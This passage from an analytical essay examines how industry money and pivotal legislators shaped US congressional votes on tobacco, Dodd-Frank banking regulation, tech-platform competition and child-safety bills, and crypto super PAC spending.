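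That vote was close partly because eight senators did not take part. The U.S. Senate's *Roll Call Vote 111th Congress* shows that two days later, with more senators present, 67 voted for cloture and still only 30 against. With one seat vacant, opponents needed 40 votes to block the bill if every senator was present, so they were ten short.

Once cloture had settled the result, opposition shrank from 30 votes to 17. In Groseclose and Snyder's model, a vote buyer builds a large majority to protect against a rival buyer, but supporters no longer needed that protection after cloture. More likely, some senators wanted to be on the winning side of a popular anti-smoking law. The House accepted the Senate's text the next day by 307 to 97 (Voteview, *Key Vote 111th Congress > House > Vote 334*).

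### How the models did

The pivot model fits both outcomes well. In 1998 nearly all Democrats and a group of mostly moderate Republicans supported the bill, but it failed at both points where it needed 60 votes. By June 2009 Democrats and their independent allies had 59 seats, compared with 45 Democrats in 1998, so they needed far less Republican help. Only half as many Republicans voted for cloture on June 8 as in 1998. The elections can account for most of the change in the cloture count. The split in the industry probably mattered less, though it may have helped supporters keep almost every Democrat and attract the Republicans they needed.

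The models also predict that opponents will try to stop a bill before it reaches the floor. In 1998, however, the committee approved the bill almost unanimously, and Lott let the Senate debate it for weeks. His influence over the amendments and the timing of votes still mattered, and the bill never got a vote on final passage.

Counting Specter, who was absent, 43 senators did not vote for cloture on the 1998 bill, two more than opponents needed to block it. This fits the prediction that a vote buyer without a strong rival will stop at about the number of votes it needs. The evidence is weak, though, because the companies spent most of their money on ads and could not control exactly how many senators the ads would sway.

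The prediction about who gets the money did worse. With no comparable spending on the other side, contributions should have gone mainly to senators who were nearly indifferent to the bill, but its consistent opponents received the most. Hall and Wayman's theory that money buys effort fits this better, because opponents had to hold up the bill for four weeks, which took more work than casting a vote.

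## Banking: the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and its partial repeal in 2018

Unlike the tobacco companies, which stopped a bill in 1998, the banks could not stop the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but they got a milder law than they would otherwise have faced. The act, which rewrote financial regulation after the 2008 crisis, passed the Senate with exactly 60 votes, and Democrats won the last of those votes by changing the text. Eight years later, Congress repealed part of the law with more votes than it needed.

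The 2010 law created a consumer protection bureau, set up a council of regulators to watch for risks to the whole financial system, tightened the rules on derivatives and let the government take over and wind down failing firms, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Senate passes sweeping financial overhaul legislation*. Its Volcker rule limited banks' trading for their own profit and their investments in hedge funds and private equity funds.

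### How Democrats came to need three Republicans

Democrats and their two independent allies held 59 Senate seats in the spring of 2010. They had lost the 60th in January, when the Republican Scott Brown won the late Ted Kennedy's seat in Massachusetts. Their first attempt to open debate on the bill got no Republican votes, and one Democrat, Ben Nelson of Nebraska, also voted no (Roll Call's *First Senate Vote on Financial Reform Bill Falls Short* (2010)). Republicans let the debate begin two days later.

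On May 19 a motion to end debate also failed. Two Maine Republicans, Susan Collins and Olympia Snowe, voted for it, but Brown voted no, as did two Democrats, Maria Cantwell and Russ Feingold (Congressional Record (2010)). Both Democrats thought the bill was too weak. They wanted a vote on restoring the old ban on combining insured commercial banking with investment banking (Los Angeles Times, *Senate vote stalls overhaul of financial regulations*). The next day the bill narrowly won two votes that each required 60 senators, and then passed. Brown, Collins, Snowe and a fourth Republican, Chuck Grassley of Iowa, voted for it (Roll Call, *Senate Hands Reid Major Win on Wall Street Reform Bill* (2010)).

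| Date | Question | Yes | No |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 26, 2010 | Cloture on taking up the bill | 57 | 41 |
| May 19, 2010 | Cloture on the bill | 57 | 42 |
| May 20, 2010 | Passage of the Senate's version | 59 | 39 |
| July 15, 2010 | Passage of the final text | 60 | 39 |
| March 14, 2018 | Cloture on the partial repeal | 67 | 31 |
| March 14, 2018 | Passage of the partial repeal | 67 | 31 |

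The House and Senate then had to agree on one text, and the Senate had to vote again. Senator Robert Byrd of West Virginia died in late June, which cut the Democratic side to 58. Feingold still refused to support the bill, leaving 57 votes if Cantwell agreed to back it. Democrats therefore needed three Republicans, and Mother Jones identified Brown, Collins and Snowe as the ones who could provide those votes. Grassley voted no in July.

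The bill had exactly 60 supporters, so any one of them could block it. Brown had the most leverage because Democrats believed he might do so.

Feingold's position is hard to explain with a single left-right line. A senator at the liberal end should prefer a weak bill to no bill, and so should never join a conservative filibuster. Feingold's refusal to help end the filibuster made Brown's vote necessary, since 58 Democrats plus Collins and Snowe would otherwise have been enough. This may have weakened the law, although Collins and Snowe had their own objections.

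Brown's leverage was also temporary. West Virginia's Democratic governor, Joe Manchin, was going to fill Byrd's seat, and Democrats would then probably need only two Republican votes. But Manchin had given no timetable, and party leaders chose to meet Brown's demands rather than wait.

### What the three Republicans obtained

The best-known concession was over a fee that neither chamber had voted on. House rules required the negotiators to cover the bill's cost, so Barney Frank, who chaired the House Financial Services Committee, proposed raising $19 billion from banks with more than $50 billion in assets and hedge funds with more than $10 billion. Brown, who had voted for the Senate's version, which had no fee, threatened to vote against the bill, according to WBUR's *Brown Remains Uncommitted After Fix To Bank Bill* (2010).

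On June 29 the negotiators met again and removed the fee. Washington Monthly's *Getting Wall Street Reform Back on Track* (2010) points out that Democrats voted for this change, which three Republican senators wanted, while the Republican negotiators voted against it because they opposed the whole bill.

To replace the fee, the negotiators counted $11 billion from closing the government's bank bailout fund early and raised deposit insurance charges on banks with more than $10 billion in assets. An analyst quoted in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Bank reform faces cosmetic changes, delay* said closing the fund had "little practical impact" because the government was not going to spend the remaining money anyway.

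If the new charges covered the other $8 billion, the financial industry saved about $11 billion rather than $19 billion. Under the new charges, hedge funds paid nothing because they hold no insured deposits, while banks with $10 billion to $50 billion in assets, which the original fee would have spared, had to contribute. The American Bankers Association complained that the charges fell on traditional banks that had not caused the crisis (HousingWire's *Senator yanks financial reform support due last minute bank tax change*).

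Brown had already helped to loosen the Volcker rule. The revised text let a bank invest up to 3% of its equity in hedge funds and private equity funds, and hold up to 3% of any one fund. *Scott Brown on Wall Street Reform* cites Boston Globe reporting that this helped Boston firms such as State Street and Fidelity and the largest Wall Street banks. American Bridge, a Democratic group, compiled the document to use against Brown, but WBUR also reported that Democrats added exceptions to secure his vote. Other lawmakers and bank lobbyists had asked for the same change, so Brown probably wasn't solely responsible for it.

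A pivotal senator may also want tougher rules. Collins was responsible for section 171, which set minimum capital requirements for large banks. During the final debate, she got Chris Dodd, the Senate Banking Committee chair, to agree that regulators should not single out an insurance company just because it followed different capital rules (Congressional Record). Such an exchange doesn't change the bill's text, but regulators and courts may consult it later. After the vote, Dodd said that the three Republicans had contributed throughout and that the bill "would not have happened without them" (Harsch, *Senate passes Wall St Reform bill in cliffhanger 60-39 vote*).

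### The money that went to Brown

The finance, insurance and real estate sector had given Brown's campaign $972,800 by April 2010, more than any other sector, according to Mother Jones' *Scott Brown* (2010). Banks, investment firms and their executives gave him another $140,000 between mid-June and July 4, while he was bargaining over the final text, and the average Republican senator received $28,000 from the industry in those weeks, according to a Boston Globe analysis described in CJR's *A Midsummer Donation Spike, With Context* (2010). Brown's spokeswoman denied any connection between the donations and his position, and said he had wanted to protect jobs in Massachusetts and keep taxes low.

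The timing of the donations is consistent with payment for the concessions, but also with other explanations. Brown represented a state with a large investment industry, so other Republican senators are a poor comparison. A Republican who had just won in a Democratic state also had good reason to oppose something he could call a new tax. And $140,000 is less than a thousandth of 1% of $19 billion, so either the industry got a very large return on its donations or they didn't decide the matter.

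In the 2012 election cycle, Brown received $5.3 million from the same broad sector, the most of any Senate candidate. Jacobson (2014), in *Jeanne Shaheen says 'Wall Street' gave Scott Brown more money than any*, put the total at about $4.2 million after leaving out most insurance and real estate donors. Some of the money may have been a reward for what he did in 2010. But the industry also had strong reason to oppose his opponent, Elizabeth Warren, who had championed the new consumer bureau and went on to win the election.

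Comparisons across the whole Senate are even harder to interpret. Senators who voted for cloture on May 19 had received 28% less from industries opposed to the bill than those who voted against cloture, according to MapLight's *Senate Blocked from Final Vote on S. 3217* (2010). But those who voted against cloture included Cantwell and Feingold, who wanted tougher rules, and the majority leader, Harry Reid, who voted no so that he could call the vote again.

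### The partial repeal of 2018

Once Dodd-Frank became law, its opponents, rather than its supporters, needed 60 Senate votes. They won one early change in December 2014, when Congress attached a provision loosening the rules on banks' derivatives trading to a large, must-pass spending package. Fifty-seven House Democrats voted for the package. *Wall Street Money Can Predict How Democrats Vote. Here's How* (Wilson and Rebala 2014) linked their votes to the money they had received from the financial industry. But because the package was must-pass, a vote for it is weak evidence of what a member thought of derivatives.

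The Roosevelt Institute's *Fifty Shades of Green* (2017) examined House Democrats who had voted for Dodd-Frank and later voted to weaken it. Studying the same people in much the same districts rules out many other explanations for a change of position. For each $100,000 a Democrat received from the financial industry, the chance of breaking with the party rose by about 13%, Courthouse News reported. Donors could still have noticed which Democrats were already changing their minds and given money to them.

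The larger change came in 2018 with S. 2155, a bill from Mike Crapo of Idaho, the Republican chair of the Senate Banking Committee. President Trump supported it, so a veto was not an obstacle. Republicans held 51 seats, but John McCain was absent, so supporters needed ten votes from outside the party to reach 60. They got 17, from 16 Democrats and one independent (ProPublica's *Senate Vote 54*).

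Seven of the 16 Democrats were running for re-election that year in states that Trump had won in 2016: Joe Donnelly, Heidi Heitkamp, Joe Manchin, Claire McCaskill, Bill Nelson, Debbie Stabenow and Jon Tester. Three others in the same position, Tammy Baldwin, Sherrod Brown and Bob Casey, voted no, so a difficult race wasn't enough on its own to make a Democrat vote yes. The roll call in USQuery's *Motion to Invoke Cloture on S. 2155* (2018) shows that the other nine who voted yes included Tom Carper and Chris Coons of Delaware, where many banks and credit card companies have operations, and Doug Jones of Alabama.

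Supporters presented the bill as help for small banks. A Louisiana senator told colleagues that overregulation of "medium-sized and community banks and credit unions" had left many people without a local branch (Congressional Record (2018)). Crapo's committee described the bill as relief for community financial institutions. Small banks operate in every state and lend to local businesses, and they had not caused the 2008 crisis, so a Democrat from Indiana or Montana could defend a vote to help them far more easily than a vote to help Wall Street. Dodd-Frank's negotiators had also protected small banks in 2010 by exempting those with less than $10 billion in assets from the higher insurance charges.

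Most provisions did concern smaller banks, according to EY's *Senate Passes Bipartisan Dodd-Frank Regulatory Relief Bill, 67-31* (2018). But the bill also raised the asset threshold at which banks automatically faced stricter federal supervision from $50 billion to $250 billion. Sherrod Brown, the committee's senior Democrat, objected that the bill weakened stress tests for all large banks, according to Carter's *Senate passes 'regulatory relief' bill* (2018). Because one bill contained both sets of changes, a senator who wanted the help for small banks had to accept the higher threshold for much larger ones.

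The Democrats who backed the bill also limited how much of Dodd-Frank Republicans could repeal. The House had passed bills that went much further, but S. 2155 left Dodd-Frank's main features intact (Cleary Gottlieb's *Senate Passes Regulatory Relief Bill* (2018)). EY judged that the Senate coalition was unlikely to accept anything broader. In May the House passed the Senate's text by 258 to 159, with 33 Democrats in favor, and Trump signed it.

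### What studies of finance money have found

The clearest evidence on contributions concerns two House votes in 2008, during the financial crisis. *The Political Economy of the US Mortgage Default Crisis* (Mian, Sufi and Trebbi, 2010) compares votes on a bill to help homeowners behind on their mortgages with votes on the $700 billion bank rescue. House members received about $81 million from finance, insurance and real estate in that election cycle, and the averages for Democrats and Republicans were similar.

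Nearly all Democrats supported the homeowner bill, so the researchers looked at Republicans. An increase of one standard deviation in a district's mortgage default rate (about two percentage points) made a Republican 12.6 percentage points more likely to vote yes. Neither contributions from the finance industry nor defaults on credit cards and car loans, which the bill did not address, made a difference.

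Contributions did predict votes on the bank rescue. A member who had received about 2.6 times as much money from the financial industry as another was roughly six percentage points more likely to vote for it. The relationship held after Mian and colleagues accounted for ideology, donations from other industries and the share of the district's residents who worked in finance. It almost disappeared among strongly conservative members.

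To test whether donors were just backing members who already agreed with them, the researchers looked at 24 members about to retire. If that were the whole explanation, earlier donations should have predicted the retirees' votes too, but they did not. This suggests that members who expected to need more donations were responding to the money. But 24 is a small group, and retiring members are also free of pressure from voters and party leaders.

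The House rejected the rescue on September 29 and passed it four days later, after 58 members switched from no to yes. Between the two votes, the stock market fell sharply, which gave members a new reason to fear failure, and leaders added tax breaks and higher deposit insurance to the bill. Members were more likely to switch if their districts had high mortgage defaults or many finance workers. The researchers do not list contributions among the factors that predicted switching.

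In *Three's Company*, Igan and Mishra (2011) studied lobbying on 47 financial bills between 1999 and 2006. By their figures, the finance sector spent roughly $570 million on lobbying in each two-year cycle. It spent about $4 million on the average bill in the study, while consumer groups spent about $20,000. None of the bills that would have tightened regulation became law, compared with 16% of those that would have loosened it. Bills against predatory lending failed 15 times.

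Congress often reconsidered similar proposals, so the researchers could check whether a legislator's position had moved toward deregulation since the previous version.

| Change | Increase in the probability of switching toward deregulation |
| --- | --- |
| Lobbying on the bill up by one standard deviation | 37 percentage points |
| A lobbyist on the bill had worked for the legislator or the legislator's committee | 2.5 points |
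| PAC contributions up by one standard deviation | 0.9 points |

The first estimate is probably much too high. Legislators switched in only 6% of cases, so a 37-point effect is hard to believe. The researchers had to guess how each firm divided its lobbying budget among bills, and they used the same lobbying figure for every legislator on a given bill. Only ten of the 47 bills had recorded votes. For the others, they treated sponsoring a bill as support and not sponsoring it as opposition, although most members who don't sponsor a bill have not gotten involved.

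Igan and Mishra's finding on well-connected lobbyists also changed between versions. *Making Friends* (2011) found that an extra dollar of lobbying had less effect when the lobbyist already had a connection to the legislator. *Three's Company*, revised in 2012, found that it had about twice as much effect when there was a connection.

When Igan and Mishra controlled for the number of amendments in each new version of a bill, the estimated effect of lobbying fell by almost a third. Lobbyists may therefore have won some votes by getting the bill changed until a legislator could support it, rather than by changing the legislator's mind.

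### How the predictions held up

The pivot model predicts that a bill's sponsors will make concessions until the last member they need accepts it, and both laws fit this well. Brown supported the 2010 bill without the fee, threatened to oppose it with the fee, and voted for it once the fee was gone. In 2018 Republicans settled for much less than the House wanted because they needed moderate Democrats. The model cannot show whether Brown would have blocked the 2010 bill, and if he was bluffing, Democrats gave up more than they had to.

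Opponents of Dodd-Frank tried to block it at the Senate's cloture votes, because they had no allies in the posts that could keep it from reaching the floor. The committee chairs and majority leaders in both chambers wanted the bill to pass.

The size of the 2010 coalition fits Groseclose and Snyder's model less well. The model predicts that supporters facing a rich industry will seek spare votes, but they had none. This is consistent with the model if the remaining Republicans disliked the bill so much that winning any of them would have cost too much. In 2018 supporters had seven votes to spare, although their opponents had far less money. The bill's broad appeal explains that majority better than a need to guard against a rival buyer.

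Vote-buying models usually assume that a buyer gives a legislator something in exchange for a vote. In 2010 Democratic leaders won Brown's vote by changing the bill, and much of the benefit went to financial firms that were still lobbying against it. Such concessions require no money, but they can lose the votes of legislators who object to them. If dropping the fee had driven Cantwell away, Brown's vote would not have been enough.

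A study that measured influence by comparing contributions with final votes would count Brown's vote in July 2010 as a defeat for the industry, even though he had used it to get the industry a better bill.

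## Technology platforms: bills on competition and child safety that never got a final vote

Roll-call votes show who stopped the tobacco bill in 1998 and who saved the Dodd-Frank Act in 2010, but two later bills on technology platforms never got a final vote. The American Innovation and Choice Online Act, which would have limited how companies such as Google and Amazon favor their own products, never reached the Senate floor in 2022. The Kids Online Safety Act, which would have made social media companies protect children from harm, passed the Senate 91 to 3 in July 2024, but the House did not vote on it that year. In each case a party leader declined to schedule the bill, so it is unclear whether the leader blocked a bill that would have passed or avoided a vote that would have failed.

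### The competition bill

Amy Klobuchar, a Minnesota Democrat, and Chuck Grassley, an Iowa Republican, introduced the competition bill (S. 2992) in October 2021. A House subcommittee had spent 16 months investigating Amazon, Apple, Facebook and Google, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022). The bill would have barred Amazon from favoring its own brands over other sellers' products and Google from placing its own reviews above others in search results (Axios' *Antitrust bill's progress sparks tech lobbying splurge* (2022)).

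Klobuchar argued that these companies run marketplaces their competitors cannot avoid and set the rules in their own favor. The bill would not break them up or stop their mergers. In a July 2022 speech, printed in the Congressional Record as *American Innovation and Choice Online Act* (2022), she pointed out that Amazon had just offered European regulators many of the changes the bill called for, while telling Americans that those changes would ruin its Prime delivery service.

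The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for the large platforms, led the campaign against the bill. The campaign, Don't Break What Works (2022), argued that the bill would raise prices, slow deliveries and keep app stores from removing software that compromises users' data. It also warned that the bill would restrict content moderation, such as removing harmful posts, and make it harder for US companies to compete with state-owned ones in China and Russia.

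In January 2022 the Senate Judiciary Committee approved the bill by 16 to 6. Only nine of the 22 members had publicly supported it beforehand, but all 11 Democrats and five Republicans voted yes. Dick Durbin, the committee's chair, had gone ahead with the vote without firm commitments from a majority. He said much of the opposition "melted away" as Klobuchar worked to win over members, according to The Intercept's *Chuck Schumer "Working Closely With Senator Klobuchar" to Whip Votes* (2022).

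Chuck Schumer, the Democratic majority leader, told the bill's advocates that it would get a floor vote only after 60 senators had committed to it. In May he promised a vote by early summer, but in late July he told donors at a fundraiser that the bill did not have 60 votes (Bloomberg Law's *Senate's Antitrust Crackdown Sputters as Schumer Signals Doubts* (2022)). A planned September vote did not happen either.

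The bill's last chance was the $1.7 trillion spending package that Congress passed in December. Schumer left the bill out and told Democrats that Mitch McConnell, the Republican leader, objected to including it. McConnell told Republican senators the opposite, according to Republican staff quoted in TIME's *Schumer Kills Bills Big Tech Feared Most* (2022). Because neither leader had to vote on the question, outsiders cannot easily tell which of them kept the bill out.

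The package did include an extra $85 million for the two agencies that enforce competition law. But Schumer also removed a clause that Google had lobbied against. The clause would have made new rules on where states can sue apply to cases already in court. Schumer said he supported the competition bill and would keep working on it. Republicans took over the House in January 2023, and their leaders opposed the bill.

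### Whether 60 senators would have voted yes

Grassley said that more than 20 Republicans were ready to vote for the competition bill and a related bill on app stores. But the president of the industry group CCIA told Edgerton and Birnbaum (2022), in *Big tech spent $95 million*, that the competition bill would already be law if its supporters had enough votes.

The committee vote gives Grassley's number some support. Five of the committee's 11 Republicans voted yes, and the same share of the Senate's 50 Republicans would be about 23. Committee members may not be typical of their party, and a sponsor has good reason to give an optimistic count. But if 20 Republicans were willing to vote yes, supporters could have lost ten of the 50 Democrats and still reached 60 votes.

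Press reports from the time name ten Democrats who had doubts or whose staff did:

- Brian Schatz, Ron Wyden, Ben Ray Luján and Tammy Baldwin asked Klobuchar to make sure that companies could still remove harmful content. Schatz and Wyden pledged to support the bill if it changed.
- The chiefs of staff of Maggie Hassan and Michael Bennet reportedly objected to making the bill a priority, as Dayen recounts.
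- Dianne Feinstein, Alex Padilla, Chris Coons and Patrick Leahy had concerns about this bill or the one on app stores, but all four voted for both in committee.

So the bill could have reached 60 votes even if all ten had voted no, but with almost no votes to spare. Other Democrats may have kept their doubts private. Some who had voted yes in committee were hesitant to do so again on the floor, according to The Hill's *Key Senate antitrust bill hangs in the balance*.

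Changing the bill to satisfy the first four Democrats could have lost Republican votes. Many Republicans thought the platforms already removed too much conservative speech, and the bill's lead Republican supporter called the requested changes "a nonstarter", according to Don't Break What Works. Democrats took a similar risk when they dropped the bank fee in 2010, but the sponsors of this bill never found a version that both sides would accept.

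### Where the companies spent their money

Google, Apple, Amazon, Meta and their trade groups spent almost $95 million on lobbying between the start of 2021 and September 2022. Lobbying reports don't divide spending among bills, so some of that money probably went to other issues.

Estimates of the advertising vary more. Brookings' *History repeats itself with Big Tech's misleading advertising* cites a Wall Street Journal count of $36 million, including more than $24 million from CCIA. In July 2022 Klobuchar put the total at around $100 million and said CCIA had spent $22 million on television ads in one week in May. In December the advocacy group Public Citizen put spending by the bill's opponents at nearly $277 million (Truthout's *Schumer Accused of Caving to Big Tech* (2022)). These totals differ too much to cover the same spending, but even the lowest is large for a campaign against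 one bill.

CCIA's ads reportedly focused on Arizona, Georgia, Nevada, New Hampshire and Wisconsin. In the first four, a Democratic senator was running for re-election that year. In Wisconsin, a Republican held the seat on the ballot, but the other senator was Baldwin, one of the Democrats who wanted changes. The American Edge Project, which Meta founded and funded, ran its own ads, in which small business owners warned Congress not to weaken American technology.

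Klobuchar took the ads as a threat to senators in close races, with the message "We are out here, and we can hurt you." This resembles Chamon and Kaplan's model, in which a group gets its way by threatening to help a legislator's opponent. But the threat seems to have been weak in at least three of the states. *Politics of AICOA and OAMA*, an Accountable Tech memo in favor of the bills, reports that Republican candidates in Arizona, Nevada and New Hampshire had praised the effort to pass competition bills. That would have made it hard for them to attack a Democrat for voting yes.

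The pressure might still have worked on Hassan, who was running in New Hampshire. In May 2022 Hassan's chief of staff urged colleagues not to push the bill to a vote before the elections, calling it risky. The aide also worked for Hassan's campaign and advised on its fundraising. The campaign had received donations from employees of all the large platforms, including the maximum $5,800 from Amazon's general counsel. Don Bolduc, a Republican running against Hassan, then attacked the senator for siding with the companies (The Intercept's *GOP Challenger Slams Sen. Maggie Hassan for Siding With Big Tech* (2022)).

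Hassan may not have been pivotal in Krehbiel's sense, because the bill might have reached 60 votes without hers. But the Senate was split 50–50, and Democrats could have lost their majority by losing one seat. A majority leader then has reason to listen to any colleague in a close race, whatever that colleague's ideological position. Advertising in such a state could therefore lead the senator to ask the leader for a delay, which could stop a bill without changing any votes.

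Schumer also received about $30,000 from the companies' lobbyists and executives while deciding whether to hold the vote, though their top lobbyists had given him nothing in the previous two election cycles (Lee, in *What to Know in Washington*). Lobbyists for Amazon, Apple and other platforms collected six-figure sums for the Democratic House and Senate campaign committees, according to Sludge's *Big Tech Lobbyists Butter Up the Dems* (2022). Critics noted that one of Schumer's daughters worked for Amazon and another for Facebook, but a spokesman denied that this affected the bill.

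The $30,000 is unlikely to have mattered much to a Senate majority leader. The party money and the danger to vulnerable colleagues are more plausible influences. Either way, most of the money does not seem to have gone toward winning over the 60th senator.

### The child safety bill

Richard Blumenthal, a Connecticut Democrat, and Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, sponsored the Kids Online Safety Act. It would have required platforms to give children the strongest privacy settings by default and to let families turn off addictive features. Its most disputed part was a "duty of care", which would have required companies to take reasonable steps to prevent harm from the use of their platforms.

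After the 91–3 Senate vote, the House Energy and Commerce Committee approved the bill in September 2024 (*Now Is the Time for Congress*, NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights (2024)). It then needed time on the House floor, which Speaker Mike Johnson and Majority Leader Steve Scalise controlled. In early December, a Republican leadership aide told Axios that the bill had a noble goal but "very problematic" solutions, and that House Republicans were worried about free speech (*House leadership punts kids online safety to next year*, Axios (2024)).

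Blackburn and Blumenthal released a revised version that weekend, with help from the social media company X. Johnson still declined to bring it up, saying that it might lead the government to censor conservative views (Fox News' *Speaker Johnson says still some concern about Elon Musk-backed online safety bill*) and that House Republicans wanted to work on a bill with the incoming Trump administration.

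The sponsors gave a different explanation, accusing the House of doing nothing "at the behest of Mark Zuckerberg", Meta's chief executive (AlterNet's *New legislation pits Speaker Mike Johnson against some very powerful Republicans*). Johnson's office replied that he had held more than 20 meetings with the bill's advocates. A lawyer for some parents who campaigned for the bill said Scalise was "choosing Big Tech money over children". Scalise's spokeswoman said he was responding to colleagues who feared that companies would limit the spread of conservative material (Bloomberg Law's *Big Tech Taps Ties to GOP Lawmakers to Stall Child Safety Bill*).

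The sponsors' accusation is difficult to check. Lobbying reports don't show how much the platforms spent on this bill alone, and a conversation with a party leader leaves much less evidence than an ad campaign in five states. A conservative House speaker could also have held the free speech objection without any lobbying.

Nobody knows whether the bill had a House majority. In December 2024 it had more than 70 House cosponsors (WSHU (2024)), about a third of the 218 votes needed to pass if every member voted. But cosponsors are usually a fraction of a bill's supporters. Democrats held just over 210 seats, so the bill would have needed fewer than ten Republican votes if every Democrat had supported it. Johnson had earlier predicted that the effort would have "a lot of support", according to NewsNation's *Kids online safety bill that had broad Senate support hits roadblock*.

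### The House version of 2026

In June 2026 House leaders brought up their own child safety package, the KIDS Act, which left out the duty of care that senators considered essential (Stanciuc (2026), in *US House passes kids online safety package, setting up a Senate fight*). The House passed it 267 to 117 under suspension of the rules, with 11 votes more than the required two-thirds.

The vote shows that a large majority wanted to pass something on child safety, but it is weak evidence of support for or against the duty of care. The procedure bars amendments, so nobody could put the duty back in, and members who wanted a stronger bill had to accept this one or vote for no bill. The leaders had therefore moved from blocking a floor vote on the Senate's bill to choosing which alternative members could vote on.

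On August 5 a Senate committee unanimously approved the Kids Online Safety Act again and sent it to the Senate floor (Hagen, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*, 2026). Several senators called the House package "toothless" (Law360, *Senate Version Of Kids' Online Safety Legislation Clears Panel*). The chambers also disagreed about whether a child safety law should override some state laws on AI (Rep. Ted Lieu's office, *Kids safety package wins House approval*, 2026). Although each chamber now had a bill with wide support, Congress could still fail to pass a law.

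### Telling a missing vote from a gatekeeper

If a bill never comes to a vote, its sponsors can claim it had enough votes to pass, and leaders who dislike it can deny it. Both would probably cite private counts that nobody else can check.

Schumer's demand for 60 commitments makes it especially hard to judge how much support the competition bill had. Suppose 45 senators firmly support a bill, 30 oppose it, and 25 would rather avoid the subject but would vote yes in public. A leader who asks for commitments in advance will count 45 votes, even though the bill would get 70 if it came to a vote. Something similar happened in Durbin's committee, where a bill with nine public supporters got 16 votes. Under Schumer's method, senators can help block a bill by staying silent, without voters knowing.

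A failed cloture vote would have been better evidence of the bill's support than a private count. Leaders sometimes call such votes to put pressure on the other party, as Democrats did on the Dodd-Frank Act in April 2010. But in 2022 many of the reluctant senators were Democrats, so a vote would have exposed a split in Schumer's own party. He therefore had reason to avoid one whether or not the bill had the 60 votes it needed.

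In the House, a discharge petition could test whether a majority supports a blocked bill, because its signatures are public. If 218 members had signed one for the child safety bill, it would have shown that Johnson was blocking a majority. Only 150 signatures would have proved much less, since some Republicans might have supported the bill but not wanted to defy their speaker.

The stated reason for delay, protecting vulnerable Democrats before the election, cannot be the whole explanation. By mid-November 2022 all of them had finished their campaigns except Raphael Warnock, who faced a December runoff in Georgia, and Schumer still did not hold a vote. Little time was left, though, and Congress had to fund the government. The Los Angeles Times' *How Big Tech defeated the biggest antitrust push in decades* (2022), based on 45 interviews, also blames personal animosity among lawmakers and a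 perception that Klobuchar was inflexible.

The House leaders objected to the duty of care in 2024 and left it out when they later wrote their own bill. This suggests that the objection was more than an excuse for delay, although the platforms wanted the same result.

The gatekeeper explanation is stronger for the child safety bill. A committee had already approved it, and House leaders objected to its contents without claiming that it would lose. Under Cox and McCubbins's theory, leaders treat a bill that divides their party this way.

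Both explanations are probably partly right for the competition bill. Support was close enough to 60 votes that Schumer could honestly doubt the bill would pass, and because he refused to hold a vote, doubtful senators never had to choose.

Grassley, who now chairs the Judiciary Committee, and Klobuchar reintroduced the competition bill in June 2026 (Roll Call's *Online competition measure again draws industry opposition* (2026)). The US Chamber of Commerce and other business groups asked the committee to reject it because they said it would slow innovation, including in AI (U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Coalition Letter in Opposition to AICOA S.4746* (2026)). If the Senate's Republican leader also keeps the bill off the floor, Schumer's personal motives will look less important. But that wouldn't show whether the bill lacks the votes to pass, because leaders of both parties may want to spare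 their members from having to vote against either the platforms or the public.

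## Cryptocurrency: the Fairshake super PAC and the stablecoin law of 2025

The technology platforms fought bills aimed at them mostly with lobbying and issue ads, but the cryptocurrency industry put much of its money into elections. Its main super PAC, Fairshake, spent heavily on the 2024 congressional races. In June 2025 the Senate passed the GENIUS Act, a stablecoin bill the industry wanted, by 68 to 30, with 18 Democrats in favor. One explanation is that Democrats feared becoming Fairshake's next target. But in September 2026 no Democrat voted for a larger crypto bill that mattered more to the industry, and the Senate blocked it.

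### How Fairshake worked

Fairshake got most of its money from a few donors. Partway through the 2024 campaign it had raised $202.9 million, according to Public Citizen's *Big Crypto, Big Spending*. Corporations gave $107.9 million of this, with most coming from the crypto exchange Coinbase and the payments company Ripple. Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, founders of the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave another $44 million, which brought the combined share to three-quarters of the total.

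The donors also publicized their gifts. In June 2024 Coinbase announced a further $25 million in a blog post, after similar gifts from Ripple and Andreessen Horowitz (Rowe 2024, *Coinbase donates $25 million to super PAC Fairshake*). By January 2025 Fairshake had announced that it held $116 million for the 2026 elections. Members of the new Congress therefore knew about the money before they voted on any crypto bill, as Chamon and Kaplan's model of electoral threats requires.

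Fairshake's affiliate Defend American Jobs supported Republicans, and its affiliate Protect Progress supported Democrats. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) describes Fairshake's method as raising a huge amount of money, using it to punish candidates who opposed the industry, and giving to allies or potential allies in both parties. AI super PACs later copied this method.

The ads seldom mentioned cryptocurrency. Those against Katie Porter, a California Democrat running for the Senate, accused her of taking money from the drug, oil and banking industries. Few voters choose a senator because of crypto policy, so ads about other issues were more likely to work. Other politicians could still see who had paid for the ads and why.

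Fairshake claimed that its candidates won 91% of their races in 2024. This is less impressive than it sounds, because crypto PACs spread small sums across many races that their candidates were almost sure to win (White 2026, *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*). Those gifts also reward loyal members of Congress, and they fit Chamon and Kaplan's prediction that a group without party loyalty will give mostly to safe seats.

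By late October 2024 Fairshake had put $140 million into dozens of races and was ready to spend more than $40 million in the final weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Crypto’s Political Money Cannon Still Has Millions to Deploy* (2024). Its main targets were two Democrats, one of them Porter. It spent more than $10 million against her in California's March primary, reportedly because it expected her to become an ally of Elizabeth Warren, a leading critic of the industry. Porter finished third, about 16 points behind the second-place candidate, and only the top two advanced. The ads may have widened that gap but probably did not decide the race.

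### Why Fairshake spent $40 million against Sherrod Brown

The other target was Sherrod Brown of Ohio, a crypto skeptic who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. Defend American Jobs spent about $40 million to help the Republican Bernie Moreno defeat him, more than a fifth of what Fairshake planned to spend that year.

Brown was likely to oppose crypto bills and was not close to being the 60th vote needed to end a filibuster, so he was not pivotal in Krehbiel's sense. Replacing him with Moreno would add one supporter, but so would winning a seat in a state where ads cost less.

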